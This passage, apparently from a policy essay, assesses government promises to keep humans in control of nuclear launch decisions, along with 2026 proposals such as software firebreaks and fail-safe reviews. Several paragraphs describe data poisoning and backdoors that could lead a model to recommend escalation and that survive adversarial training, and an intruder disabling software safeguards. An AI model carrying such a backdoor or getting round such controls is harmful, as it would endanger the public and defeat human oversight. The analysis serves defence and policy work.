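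Guerra, who works for the campaign group Win Without War, supports the bill and, unusually, cites data poisoning as part of the case for it, warning that attackers could corrupt training data to make a model recommend escalation. Guerra also points out, as the official texts do not, that staff may use up the time the AI was supposed to save if they have to confirm by hand that nobody has poisoned the data behind a warning.

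Guerra is more hopeful about fixing data poisoning than the evidence allows, writing that developers can deal with it during production by, for example, looking for anomalies and training models on attacks. Those methods help, but backdoors have survived adversarial training, and some poisoned data does not look anomalous. Guerra considers a law on human control essential but insufficient, and would combine it with safety research and confidence-building measures between Washington and Beijing, such as notifying each other of missile launches.

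### The reasons compared

The adopted texts differ in their force and in the reasons behind them.

| Text | Does it bind? | Main reason | Does it mention tampering with AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | No. A later administration can replace it | Avoiding unintended escalation | No |
| Joint American, British and French promise, 2022, repeated in 2025 | No | Responsibility and long-standing policy | No |
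| Biden and Xi's statement, 2024 | No | Prudence and responsibility | No |
| US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 | It is law, but only declares a policy | Keeping AI from weakening nuclear safeguards | Not directly |
| General Assembly resolution, 2025 | No. It is a recommendation | Error, bias, lost time and weaker human control | Yes, briefly |

Governments have not explained why they leave hacking out, but there are some plausible reasons. A state that said its launch systems could be hacked might encourage attackers and make its deterrent look unreliable. It would also face awkward questions about warning and planning software, which several of these governments want to improve with AI. McGuire, for example, calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong and expects AI to be hugely beneficial for early warning. Another possible reason is that the 2022 promises predate most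 of the published experiments on backdoors in large language models.

A government's reason for promising human control affects what it has to do. If the aim is to keep a person responsible, it is enough for a person to make the decision. If the aim is to guard against error, the government also needs to test the software. Guarding against tampering requires further measures, including records of where the training data came from, control over who can change the weights, and a source of warning that doesn't pass through the model. None of the texts in the table calls for these measures.

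### Proposals from 2026

Several organisations have tried to make the general principle more specific. The Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, has been among the most active. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), an editorial in the association's journal, Arms Control Today, its director Daryl Kimball calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient. Kimball writes that governments have not agreed on definitions or a way to hold each other to account, and that the nuclear-armed states have not held sustained talks on how each would apply the principle.

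Kimball wants the major nuclear powers to formally commit to human control, ideally in a binding agreement. They could also hold technical talks on automatic "firebreaks", which would stop an AI system from taking actions that lead to nuclear escalation. And they could give up plans that depend on retaliating promptly, which would reduce the pressure to trust a fast machine.

Kimball's editorial bases its case on the dangers of distorted information, speed and automation bias, and doesn't discuss hacking. But hacking matters to the design of the firebreaks, because an intruder might disable one built as software on the same network, along with the system it was meant to restrain. A simple physical device that an AI system couldn't operate would be a much better safeguard. Giving up prompt retaliation would also help against hijacking by leaving more time for checks.

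Kimball had made the broader case to an assembly of Nobel laureates in Italy in July. The text of those remarks, the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), quotes the head of US Strategic Command as saying in March that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission, where they help interpret large streams of data. That is compatible with the American promise, which never excluded AI from analysis. In November the association's journal published *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), which argues that security agreements must turn the principle of human launch authority into working safeguards.

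In September, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers, proposed that every nuclear-armed state carry out fail-safe reviews that cover AI. Rivals wouldn't need to reach any agreement first. A fail-safe review is a periodic, comprehensive and independent examination of a country's nuclear weapons and related systems, intended to make accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use as unlikely as possible. The United States held one in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in 2021.

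The organisation argues that such reviews should look beyond the launch decision, because AI is entering intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support. It also says too few people could carry out these reviews. Developers of the most advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI, so neither group can easily see where new weaknesses might appear.

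Fail-safe reviews fit the hijacking problem better than the other proposals do. A government's own reviewers could examine weights, training records and contracts that no foreigner would see. They could ask who had access to a model before delivery and whether officers could still see raw sensor data. They couldn't certify that a large model was free of tampering, but they might find that a supplier had never kept the records needed to investigate. A government has to repeat the review whenever engineers replace or retrain a model, and it can ignore or bury the findings.

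### Why a promise about software is hard to check

Arms control treaties have usually limited things that inspectors can count. New START, which expired early in 2026, was the last treaty that capped the American and Russian arsenals. It let each side inspect the other's bases and check its missiles and bombers. A promise about human control is much harder to verify, because it concerns what a computer can do and what people would do in an emergency.

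Suppose two states agreed to let each other inspect their launch software. One could show the inspectors a program that always waits for a human order, then install a different version after they left. The change might take minutes, and satellites could not detect it. Inspectors could detect the switch by comparing cryptographic hashes, but only if they could keep checking the computer actually in use. Few governments would let a rival attach a monitoring device to their nuclear command system, since the rival might use it to break in.

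The inspection would also have to cover everything else that could send an order. Proving that none of the American system's many components contains an automatic launch function is much harder than proving that one does. If a component used a large learned model, inspectors couldn't determine how it would behave in every situation, even with full access to its weights.

Vaddi points out that countries keep their military use of AI secret. The continuing uncertainty about Perimeter shows how long a state can keep such information hidden.

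Revealing more about how a state's launch system works makes its promise easier for others to believe, but it also helps attackers plan. Some physical safeguards might avoid this problem. For instance, a state could demonstrate, without revealing any code, that its crews must turn keys by hand. That would show that the crews had to act, but not whether their order had come from a person.

### What an unverified promise can still do

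A promise that nobody can check may still influence the government that made it. Officials who write the requirements for a new command system can cite the promise when they insist on a manual step, and lawyers can cite it when a contractor offers to remove one. Legislators can ask about it at hearings. Officers who train under a rule of human control may object to changing it, and a government that breaks the promise risks having that leaked.

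Pentagon staff thought the sentence making the American promise was strange in 2021, but Britain and France had made similar promises by 2022, and China had by 2024. In 2025 the General Assembly urged other nuclear-weapon states to do the same. Diplomats can now hold a government that builds an automatic launch system to this standard.

It is harder to show that these promises have changed any weapon. The Pentagon's first reaction suggests that it had no wish to automate launch decisions and so gave up little by promising not to. A promise is tested most when a government sees an advantage in breaking it, such as when it fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack. An unverified promise also does little to reassure a rival, who may assume it is being broken and automate in response.

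Hacking would be a useful reason to add for this purpose, because it appeals to a state's own interests. A government that keeps humans in control only to meet an international standard may be tempted to cheat if it thinks others are cheating. A government that fears an intruder could fire or disable its weapons has a reason to keep humans in control whatever its rivals do, even without inspections. But the same fear can also lead to automation. In the 580-player wargame, some teams planned to automate retaliation because they knew their command system was vulnerable.
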